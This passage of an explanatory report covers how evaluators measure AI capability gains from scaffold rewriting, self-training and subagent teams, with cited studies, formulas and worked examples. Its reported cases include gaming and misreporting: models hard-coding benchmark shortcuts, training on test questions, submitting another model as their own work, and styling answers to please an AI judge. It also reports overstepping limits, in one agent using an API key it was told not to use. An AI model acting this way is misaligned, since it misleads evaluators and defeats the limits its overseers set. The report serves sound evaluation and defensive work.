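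Neither commercial scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, clearly outperformed the scaffold METR compared it with. METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed its time horizon.

The comparison covers two models from 2025, and it may be a little unfair to the commercial products. People usually supervise Claude Code and Codex, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although no user was present. Still, if teams of engineers could not clearly beat a simple loop, a model that starts from that loop would probably gain little on similar tasks from a better general-purpose scaffold. It might gain more from one designed for a particular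 job.

The results from Huang and colleagues show where a weak start matters most:

| Scaffold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Web research | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Rewritten by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Built by people for each kind of work | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

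Most of the overall gain came from web research, where the starting scaffold had no search tool and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one. Almost any competent engineer would have added one. The 11-point gain on general tasks is more interesting because the improved scaffold scored higher than the one people had built. But Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also chose tasks on which better scaffolds usually scored higher, so the gains would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks.

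Starting the model with the best public scaffold saves it time and keeps a weak starting scaffold from lowering its score. A second test that starts with a bare scaffold shows whether the model could have managed without the public one. In both tests, the final score determines whether the model crosses the threshold, regardless of how much it improved.

### Separating real gains from shortcuts and extra computing

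A rewritten scaffold may score higher because it exploits a quirk of the tasks or because it uses more computing. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separate these causes with four scores:

- S_old is the original scaffold's score.
- S_old+ is the original scaffold's score when it gets as much computing per task as the new one uses.
- S_new is the new scaffold's score.
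- S_clean is the new scaffold's score after the assessor disables its shortcuts.

The total gain is then

S_new − S_old = (S_new − S_clean) + (S_old+ − S_old) + (S_clean − S_old+)

The first term on the right is the gain from shortcuts, the second is the gain from extra computing and the third is everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four scores are 50, 56, 70 and 62, in the order listed. The total gain is 20 points, with 8 from shortcuts, 6 from extra computing and 6 from a better scaffold.

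When reaching a verdict, the assessor should leave out the 8 points from shortcuts, since they would disappear on a real target. The extra computing should count if it fits within the bootstrapping budget. The assessor should therefore compare the threshold with the higher of S_clean and S_old+, which is 62 here. If the threshold were 65, using the raw score of 70 would give the wrong verdict.

Ding and colleagues applied this method to 25 combinations of models, tests and rewriting systems, and found a statistically significant gain on the practice tasks in 21 of them. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. Some shortcuts probably went undetected, so real improvement accounts for at most the remaining third.

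In most of these combinations, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote scaffolds for weaker models, but in three it rewrote its own. Its score on multiple-choice questions about research mathematics rose by 48.6 points, entirely because of a shortcut. In 21 of the 35 practice questions, one option was a stock sentence saying that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved. That option was right every time, so the new scaffold included an instruction to pick it without solving the problem. On a test of creative associations, three-quarters of the gain came from extra computing. On SWE-bench, its score did not improve.

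#### When unseen tasks don't help

Testing on unseen tasks reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on those tasks. The stock sentence also appeared in some of the mathematics questions in the final test. With a rewritten scaffold, one small model correctly answered all 53 questions that contained the sentence, but only 22 of the other 71.

In another test, models had to do household chores in a simulated home described in text. Opus 4.8 wrote a 503-line program that did the chores in place of a very small model, which it never called. The program matched the fixed wording of the tasks and relied on the usual locations of objects. It did almost perfectly on unseen chores, including kinds that the researchers had held back, because the same template had generated them.

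Unseen tasks should therefore come from a different source, and somebody should check the new scaffold for hard-coded answers. Ding and colleagues have an AI agent look for shortcuts and a person check what it finds. The reviewer also has to consider whether a shortcut would work outside the test. A burglar couldn't use a script that opens a simulated lock by recognising its label. But if a script breaks into every copy of a widely used program, it is useful to an attacker whether or not it calls a model.

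Another common safeguard is to choose the best version using a separate set of tasks, but this is unreliable. When Ding and colleagues tried it, the chosen scaffold did better on the final test in 10 of 16 combinations and worse in 6.

#### Equal computing

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared scaffold rewriting with simply trying again. They tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and let the models see whether each attempt had passed. On average, the models solved 67.6% of the tasks in one attempt with the original scaffold and 82.0% in five independent attempts. Over five rounds of rewriting, they solved 79.0% at least once, but only 69.7% in a single attempt with the best rewritten scaffold.

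They then split the tasks into 45 for training, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. The original and rewritten scaffolds both averaged 63.2% on the final test. Each of the 34 tasks is worth about 3 points, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed, but one close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30 points could not.

Rewriting scaffolds worked much better on unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, a model must work out a game's rules and goal by playing it. Wang and colleagues started with a good hand-built scaffold and gave each method the same 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only learn from its earlier attempts and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its scaffold. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2 with the same change. The models wrote tools to compare successive screens and mark routes they had tried. Each rewritten scaffold was for a single game,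 so these results don't show that the tools would help elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues think that rewriting helps when a task is hard and unfamiliar and gives plenty of detailed feedback. If they are right, Terminal-Bench is a poor guide to some dangerous tasks. Breaking into an unfamiliar network may be more like the games, because each failed command reveals something about the target. A laboratory procedure that takes a week to fail gives a model much less feedback. The practice tasks should therefore provide about as much feedback as the real task would.

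### Protecting the grader

A model that can edit its own scaffold may find it easier to fool the grader than to do the work. The assessor should keep the answers and the scoring program on a machine the model can't reach, and give the model only the results it needs for practice. METR runs an AI scanner over its records to look for cheating, and people review whatever it flags. The same check is worthwhile on the practice runs and the final test.

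A scaffold can game a test without leaving signs of tampering. The creativity test that Ding and colleagues used gives higher scores to larger sets of good answers, so a scaffold can raise its score by producing more of them. For tasks that needed an AI judge, Huang and colleagues used the same one during practice and in the final test. A scaffold that had learned to write in a style the judge scored highly would keep that advantage on unseen tasks. An assessor can check for this by having experts or a different judge re-mark a sample of the final answers.

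Faults in the grader can also make a real but trivial fix look like a new ability. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and regraded those runs. If a model had removed the extra whitespace itself, its score would have risen even though its answers were no better. Evaluators can keep such faults out of the measured gain by correcting them before the test and then rescoring the original scaffold.

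Good unseen tasks take a lot of work to prepare. One participant in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* says that timing people on two sets of long tasks took several researcher-years and the results are still incomplete. An assessor who has only a few unseen tasks should keep them for the final test, since every practice run on a task makes it less useful as a check.

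## Testing what a model gains by training itself

An assessor can read a scaffold line by line, but nobody can tell what a model has learned by looking through the billions of weights that training changed. The assessor has to test the trained copy to find out.

A model can change its own weights in two ways. It can write or select the training data and leave the training to people or a fixed program, or it can run the whole training process. Training adds to a model's bootstrapped score only when the model being trained is a copy of itself. In most published tests of the second method, one model trains a different one, so the tests measure how well a model can train other models but don't show how much it could improve itself.

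### The loop and its checker

The first route is usually a loop in which the model attempts many problems, a checker accepts some of the attempts, the model trains on those, and the trained model tries again. The checker might be an answer key, a set of software tests or a program that verifies proofs. The loop can work because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on its own reasoning. GPT-J wrote out its reasoning on common-sense questions with five options, and the researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right option. Where it failed, they showed it the right option and asked for reasoning that led there. They fine-tuned the original model on everything they had kept, then repeated the process. GPT-J's score rose to 72.5%, from 36.6% when they only prompted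 it with worked examples. Fine-tuning on the answers without any reasoning gave 60.0%. On school arithmetic problems, the same method reached only 10.7%.

The answer key was outside help, so a bootstrapping budget has to account for it. It was also a weak check on the model's reasoning, because a model that guesses among five options is right a fifth of the time.

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the checker. Suppose that a share p of the model's attempts are right, and that the checker accepts a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones. The share of the new training data that is right is

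pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If p is 10%, a is 95% and b is 5%, about 68% of the data is right. If the problems are harder and p is 1%, the same checker produces data that is only 16% right, because there are far more wrong answers for every right one. Harder tasks therefore need a more accurate checker to produce data of the same quality. If p is zero, the model produces no right answers to train on.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, judged training data by its effect instead. Qwen2.5-7B read a short passage and wrote notes on it, such as a list of things the passage implied. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on the passage and the notes, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. They then trained the model to write the kind of notes that had led to high scores. Copies answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after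 training on the passage alone, and 39.7% after training on the passage and the model's first notes. After two rounds of training the model to write better notes, the figure rose to 47.0%, slightly higher than with notes from the much stronger GPT-4.1.

This method can grade notes that nobody could mark right or wrong, but it requires training the model separately on each set of notes and then giving it a test with known answers. Repeated updates also made the model forget earlier passages. A model that trains itself on one skill may get worse at others, so an assessor needs to test the trained copy on every ability the threshold covers.

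### Agents that run the whole job

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested the second route. The researchers gave each agent a base model, which has finished its main training run but has not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The agent had ten hours, one H100 chip and internet access to raise the model's score on one test. It got no starter code or training data. The researchers used four base models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests covering mathematics, science, coding, health advice, creative writing and function calling (writing correct commands for other software). Computing for each job cost up to about $30.

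In one job, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, timed out after nearly six hours. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, tracked down a missing configuration file, and later trained again on 30,000. The score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and the agent itself cost $4.62 to run.

For comparison with human teams, Rank and colleagues tested the official versions of the same four models, which their developers had fine-tuned for general use. The table also includes two newer agents from *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Those two were tested on a later version of the benchmark, which its makers had changed to make cheating harder. The last column shows what share of the gap between the base models' scores and the official versions' scores each row closes.

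| What the researchers tested | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.5 | 0% |
| Base models trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 6% |
| Base models, untrained but shown a few examples | 18.1 | 24% |
| Base models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| Base models trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 | 60% |
| Base models trained by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | 66% |
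| Official versions | 51.1 | 100% |

Agents went from closing almost none of the gap to closing most of it in about a year, counting from Anthropic's release of Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Human teams are still ahead on average, but they used far more computing power, often thousands of GPU-hours, and they were building models for general use. To compare skill alone, an assessor would give human engineers the same chip, the same ten hours and the same single test.

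Agents sometimes train a model to beat its official version on narrow targets. When they trained SmolLM3-3B for function calling, the best result was 91%, against 84% for the official version. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists results for the same model trained by a newer agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 93.5% on function calling but only 13.6 on creative writing, where the official version scored 49.2. Post-training is also just one part of AI development, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence that AI cannot yet automate the whole process.

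#### Cheating by training on the test

In the largest win that Rank and colleagues describe, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. This result needs some caution, because the same agent used that test's questions to train three of the four base models. An AI judge checked for such cheating, and any job it flagged received the base model's score.

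Other agents cheated too. MiniMax M2.5 put all 448 questions of a science test into its training data and repeated them ten times. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts, submitted the official version of the model as its own work. Opus 4.6, the best agent in that study, was also flagged for cheating most often, 12 times in 84 runs. It sometimes copied test problems and changed the function names.

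These shortcuts leave traces in the data or the weights. An assessor can search the training data for test questions, including reworded ones, and compare the submitted model's weights with the original model's to check that it was derived from the original. Unpublished test questions are safer still, because the agent can't download them.

#### From small models to a copy of itself

These results probably overstate what a frontier model could gain by training itself. Much of the improvement came from getting the base models to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent can reach around 30 points mostly by teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its answers. A finished frontier model has already had that training.

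To measure how much a model gains by training itself, the assessor should let it train a copy of itself and test that copy against the original, with the best available prompt and scaffold for each. The assessor needs to repeat this several times because a single run can be misleading. GPT-5.2's runs averaged 52.5% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 40.8 points. The scaffold also affects the result. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7 in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7 in an open-source one. More time helped, but for how long depended on the model. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten.

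A developer can also train a model to be better at training models. Gao and colleagues turned published research into 281 practice tasks, had frontier models work on them, and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 324 of the best sessions. Its average on the benchmark rose from 13.1 to 30.0, and the number of jobs in which it completed a valid training run rose from 15 of 28 to all 28. The experiment shows that a model's skill at training can rise substantially without a new main training run, so a developer that has measured this skill should measure it again after any such fine-tuning. It does not show that the gains would compound, because Gao and colleagues did not use the improved model to train its own successor.

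OpenAI now includes this kind of task in its tests of AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes PostTrainBench Lite, which gives an agent five hours and covers 12 pairings of a base model and a test. The score for each is

(trained model − base model) / (official version − base model)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The cap means that the test cannot register how far an agent has beaten a human team. It is a good measure of whether an agent can do the job and a poor one of how far self-training could go.

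### When nobody can check quickly

Software is well suited to self-training because a program either passes its tests or fails them, often within seconds. An attack on a copy of a computer system is similar because it either succeeds or fails. Self-training should therefore raise the most concern in cybersecurity and AI research.

Creative writing and health advice have no answer key, and in the experiments by Rank and colleagues an AI judge scored both. No agent got its models above 10.2 on average in creative writing, compared with 70.2 for the official versions. Newer agents do better partly by having a larger model write the training data. Gao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger teacher model in 10 of its 28 jobs, six of them in writing or health advice. A strong teacher can make up for the lack of an answer key, but a frontier model has no stronger public model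 to learn from.

Keeping only the practice sessions that succeeded may not be enough, even where results are easy to measure. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their model on three selections of sessions and tested each version on PostTrainBench Lite, which is scored out of 100. Keeping sessions that had improved the trained model gave a score of 26.1, keeping those without known bad habits gave 30.7, and requiring both gave 53.3. They trained only once on each selection, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. Their model still scored zero on competition mathematics. Sessions on hard mathematics had rarely produced an improvement, so the filters had removed most of them and the model had few to learn from.

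Laboratory biology has both problems. An experiment can take days or weeks, it can fail for reasons unrelated to the plan, and somebody has to carry it out. If each result takes a week, a four-week budget allows at most four rounds of feedback, while a model fixing software could go through thousands. The model could practise on questions with known answers or use another model to grade its plans. It might then get better at answering questions, or at writing plans that the grader scores highly, without getting better at laboratory work.

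An assessor can reasonably expect self-training to add less in such a field, but should not assume it adds nothing. Some parts of the work, such as analysing data, happen on a computer and are easy to check. Automation may also shorten the wait for results. OpenAI is preparing for models that reach its Critical level in biology, and it counts laboratory automation among the bottlenecks it wants to monitor.

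### Abilities brought out and abilities created

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems, trains itself, and then solves 60%. It may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at something it could already do. People often associate learning something new with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and becoming more reliable with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples.

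Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the training method does not determine whether training elicits a capability or creates one. They define a model's accessible support as what it could practically produce before training, within limits on sampling, search and further training. In their terms, training is elicitation if it makes those behaviours more likely and creation if it brings new behaviours within reach. This use of "elicitation" is narrower than the one common in safety testing.

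The mathematics shows why the two are easy to confuse. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. Let p₀(y) be the original probability of an answer y, R(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is a new distribution q in which

q(y) is proportional to p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Training can take a model from solving a problem 1% of the time to solving it 60% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁵, or about 148, which raises them from 1 to 99 to about 1.5 to 1. The training only shifted probability between answers the model already gave, though the result looks like a new ability. If the original model had given the right answer a probability of exactly zero, no reward could have raised it.

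Language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu look at which behaviours a model can reach in practice. Some behaviours are already common, and others are rare but turn up with enough sampling. A third group lies behind a barrier, because the model would have to get through a long series of unlikely steps without losing its way. Search, tools and feedback on partial progress can get it through those steps, and this is where they think reinforcement learning can help create abilities. The last group contains behaviours the model cannot reach at all without new information or a different way of learning.

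An assessor can look for the difference by sampling the original model many times on problems that only the trained copy solved. If the original model's chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At p = 1%, 500 attempts would almost certainly produce a success. If 1,000 attempts produce none, p is probably below 0.3%. The test also requires a reliable checker, and it is of little use for multiple-choice questions, where enough guesses will find the right option.

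Results from the untrained base models in PostTrainBench suggest that much of the gain there was elicitation. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised their average score from 7.5 to 18.1 without changing the weights. That gain is more than half of the improvement Opus 4.6 achieved by training. Li and Liu ran no experiments, and they offer accessible support as a way of thinking about the issue, without a single method of measuring it. What counts as accessible also depends on the number of attempts allowed, since a behaviour that is out of reach in ten attempts may be within reach in 10,000.

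#### What follows for the assessment

If training only brought out an ability, the ability seems to belong to the model the assessor tested, and an assessment that missed it was wrong about that model. If training created the ability, the trained copy looks more like a new model, and a developer could fairly say that its first assessment was correct and that the copy needs its own.

That reply makes sense if somebody else trains the copy a year later at great expense, but it is much less convincing if the model can train the copy itself overnight. Whoever holds the weights then has both the original and the copy, and it makes no difference to a victim whether the attacker's model learned to break into a network through that training or could already do it once in a hundred attempts. The bootstrapped score should therefore count both new abilities and those the model already had but could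 not use reliably.

Distinguishing abilities that training elicits from those it creates is still useful for forecasting. Sampling the original model many times gives some idea of what further training could elicit, but it is a poor guide to abilities that training creates. Assessing those requires longer training runs and a wider safety margin.

Some of the abilities that training creates come from copying a stronger model. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training a small model on a larger one's explanations improved it about as much as a tenfold increase in its original training compute would have, while using roughly 2.5% of the compute of the original run. Anthropic's old 1% rule would have excluded training of that size.

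### Who can train the model

| Who | What they can train | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A user limited to an interface | Only other models, using data this one writes | How much its data improves a good public model |
| A customer with fine-tuning access | A copy on the developer's servers, by the methods on offer | Data the model writes, sent through the real service with its filters on |
| A thief with the weights | A copy, by any method they can afford | Both routes, on a version without safety training |
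| The developer's own agents | Whatever their permissions and computing power allow | Both routes, with those permissions |

Users who reach a closed model through an interface can't access its weights, but they can still use the model to improve an open one. Gao and colleagues did this by fine-tuning an open model on frontier models' sessions. The open model is the one that improved, so its score does not belong in the closed model's bootstrapped score. A developer deciding who may use the closed model should still consider that users could improve open models with it.

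Customers who fine-tune a model can upload data that the model wrote, but the developer controls the training method and can inspect the data. A filter may block openly dangerous examples but let through a set of ordinary programming exercises that also makes the model better at cyberattacks. The assessor should therefore measure what the trained copy can do, as well as how many bad files the filter catches.

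Computing power is the main limit on a thief who wants to train a stolen model. The $30 jobs in PostTrainBench trained models small enough for one chip, but a frontier model may need a large cluster, so the assessor has to estimate the cost for the model in question. A thief can also pay for training and get no benefit. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, self-training produced no gain on single attempts.

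The developer's agents may be able to use private data and unpublished methods. OpenAI encrypts Astra's saved weights, monitors all of the model's tool use inside the company and has staff on call who can stop a job. If these controls work, they limit what an agent can train. Written instructions are less dependable. Rank and colleagues told agents not to use an OpenAI access key to generate training data. About two and a half hours into one job, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted the rule and looked for other data. By the seventh hour, after several failed training runs, it used the key anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in its working memory. If a budget excludes outside models, the developer should enforce this by removing the agent's access to them.

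## Testing delegation to subagents and repeated attempts

A model that cannot train anything may still be able to start more copies of itself. It can have ten copies try the same problem, divide a job among them, or have one check another's work. Copies also help with jobs that are too long for a single instance, which can take in only so much text at once and starts to lose track of earlier text and decisions as the job goes on. If each subagent handles one part and reports back briefly, no instance has to hold the whole job in memory.

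As with rewritten scaffolds, some of the gain may come simply from extra computing power, which a single agent might have used just as well.

### Why repeated attempts need a checker

A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. But those 50 attempts produce, on average, 2.5 right answers and 47.5 wrong ones. Someone who can't tell which are right and picks one at random has a 5% chance of picking a right answer, the same as with a single attempt.

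As with self-training data, the checker has to be very accurate when successes are rare. If it accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, only half of the answers it accepts in this example are right. If it instead accepts only one wrong answer in 1,000, that share rises to 98%.

An attacker can quickly test 50 exploits on a copy of the target, but testing 50 laboratory protocols would be slow. The assessor should therefore count a success among 50 tries only if the real user could identify which try succeeded. Otherwise, the assessor should score only the answer the model would pick.

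Checking also makes long jobs easier to finish. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If a reliable checker catches every failed step and the model can try each step up to three times, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, and all ten succeed 99% of the time. This takes about 11 step attempts on average. If the model could check only the finished job, it would need up to 11 attempts at the whole job, or 110 steps, for the same 99% chance.

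### Mistakes that copies share

These calculations assume independent attempts, but copies of one model have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. An average success rate of 5% can hide very different patterns:

| How the 5% average arises | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries |
|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 92% |
| 10% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% |
| 50% on a tenth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 10% |

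An assessor can find out which pattern applies by running many attempts at each task and recording the results task by task.

Shared mistakes also make the ten-step job harder. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of being impossible for the model, and the model succeeds at the other steps often enough to keep its average at 90%. With three checked tries per step, it finishes the job 60% of the time, down from 99%. If the checker is another copy of the model, it may also miss the first copy's mistakes. If every step were possible but the checker missed half the mistakes, the model would finish the job 58% of the time.

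A single agent and a team built from the same model can fail on many of the same questions. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 questions that each required four linked facts, once as a single agent and once as a team. In the team, a planner split the question into steps, workers took the steps in turn, and another instance combined the results. The single agent answered 389 questions correctly and the team answered 337. If their errors had been independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 614 questions. The actual number was 461, probably because the same questions were hard for both. A perfect checker choosing between the two answers would have added only 72 correct answers to the single agent's total.

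### One agent with the same budget

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reported that a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model, as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. When asked for the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system found them by dividing up the job, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

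However, Anthropic thought that such teams work mainly because they use enough tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. This suggests that using more tokens produced a lot of the team's gain, though not necessarily 80% of it, because the gain was measured on a different test.

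The control for delegation is one agent with the same total budget. Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and several kinds of team the same cap on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. The table gives average accuracy for four models on two sets of questions.

| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Team taking steps in turn | Team that debates | Several answers, one picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
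| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Two of the teams did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, but that is too few for any useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, though by less than a point at the largest budgets. The comparison may even have favoured the teams, because in the experiment with 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much reasoning in the team as alone, under the same cap.

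The single agent gained almost nothing beyond 1,000 tokens, but it was answering short factual questions. A team of agents on a long engineering job may keep making progress for millions of tokens. An assessor therefore needs a curve of performance against tokens used for the kind of task the threshold covers.

Tran and Kiela also give a mathematical reason to expect little from teamwork itself. Let C be everything a single agent can see, M the messages that team members pass on, and Y the right answer. The team derives M from C, so M can't contain more information about Y:

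I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A perfect single agent would therefore do at least as well as a team that works only from the messages. But real models make poorer use of long or confusing text, and the team beat the single agent when 70% of the context was replaced with random tokens. The argument also doesn't cover subagents that search the web or run experiments, because their messages can contain information that wasn't in the context, C.

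#### Jobs that divide well and jobs that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same total number of working rounds. On financial research, the best team structure raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could follow several lines of research at once.

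On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent averaged 56.8%, while the best team structure averaged 34.6% and the worst 17.0%. To make a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in results, and the AI models date from 2025, so 45% is not a safe cut-off for deciding whether to test a team. They also report that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately, and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that checked the results. Those figures estimate the extra work that poor coordination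 caused, and by their count teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

#### Running the control

Suppose that the threshold is 65 and the bootstrapping budget is $1,000. These scores are invented:

| System | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, ordinary run | $20 | 48 |
| One agent, one long run | $1,000 | 57 |
| One agent, 50 runs, with the model picking the answer | $1,000 | 62 |
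| A team the model organises itself | $1,000 | 67 |

The team scores 67, which is 19 points more than the ordinary run. One agent making repeated attempts for the same money would score 62, so delegation added 5 of those points. The model crosses the threshold because the assessor uses the best score achieved within the budget, which is the team's 67. If the team had scored 60, the assessor would use the 62 from repeated attempts, and the model would be below the threshold.

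The single agent needs the same tools as the team. It should also be able to save notes, clear its memory and continue working. Otherwise, the assessor will attribute to delegation gains that a single agent could have made by keeping notes. The assessor should match the resources the systems actually use, because systems with the same cap may use very different amounts.

### Large teams and the help they had

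Computer-checked mathematics suits delegation unusually well because a large proof can be split into thousands of smaller statements, and a program called Lean checks the proof of each one.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a human-designed platform. The agents used its map of how the statements depended on one another to decide what to prove next.

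Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. A team of 1,000 agents, running an early version of Fable 5.2, produced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens. The agents used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes, but Anthropic had given them a list of milestones and 47 lemmas, or smaller results, from the first project. Because the model, the team size and the starting materials all changed, the two runs don't show how much the larger team contributed.

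Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a list price of $40 per million output tokens, so the second run's output would cost about $80,000. The text the agents read would cost extra. $80,000 is far above the $1,000 allowed for a novice in the earlier example but well within the $1 million allowed under the 1% rule. An attacker would also need somewhere to run the agents. Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its runs with 100 agents because the single machine they shared ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

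Time limits favour a team over a single agent even when both have the same money to spend. The 1,000 agents worked for a combined 28,700 hours, so one agent at the same pace would need more than three years. The newsletter *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5* cites Anthropic data in which teams of Mythos agents write large programs three times as fast as one agent. If the budget sets a deadline, the assessor should apply it to both the team and the single agent. An extra test that gives the single agent the same money but no deadline shows how much of the team's advantage comes from speed.

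Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a project in which people directed the agents much more closely. Axiom Math, an AI company, produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, and the work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. On the project's website, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 human contributors and show the plan they gave the agents at the start (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

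| Project | What people supplied | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system, 2025 | A lead model and cheaper subagents | Divided up each question and searched |
| Fermat, first run | Prove2Me and occasional instructions about priorities | Chose and proved intermediate theorems |
| Fermat, second run | 60 statements to prove, 47 lemmas, definitions, tools, lead and helper roles, and 19 automatic reminders | Divided up the work, kept track of it and wrote the proofs |
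| Axiom's classification proof | A plan with 108 milestones, and direction from engineers and mathematicians | Wrote proofs under that direction |
| Experiments by Tran and Kiela and by Kim and colleagues | The team structures | Worked within them |

None of these projects is a clean test of bootstrapped delegation, though the second Fermat run comes closest. In a clean test, the assessor would give the model a task, tools, a budget and permission to start copies of itself, and the model would decide whether and how to delegate.

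The assessor should also try a lead-and-helper structure, since an attacker can read about it and copy it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results, but struggle to coordinate as equals. Testing a model only in a team of equals might therefore underestimate what it can do.

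### Teams that mix models

If every subagent is a copy of the model under test, the whole gain belongs to that model. Attribution is harder when the model uses others. In Anthropic's 2025 system, Sonnet 4 worked for Opus 4, so the 90.2% gain belongs to the pair. The assessor can separate their contributions by changing one member of the team at a time. In this invented example, the threshold is 70:

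| Lead | Subagents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model | None | 58 |
| Tested model | Cheap public model | 72 |
| Cheap public model | Copies of itself | 51 |
| Tested model | Another company's stronger model | 83 |
| Another company's stronger model | Copies of itself | 82 |

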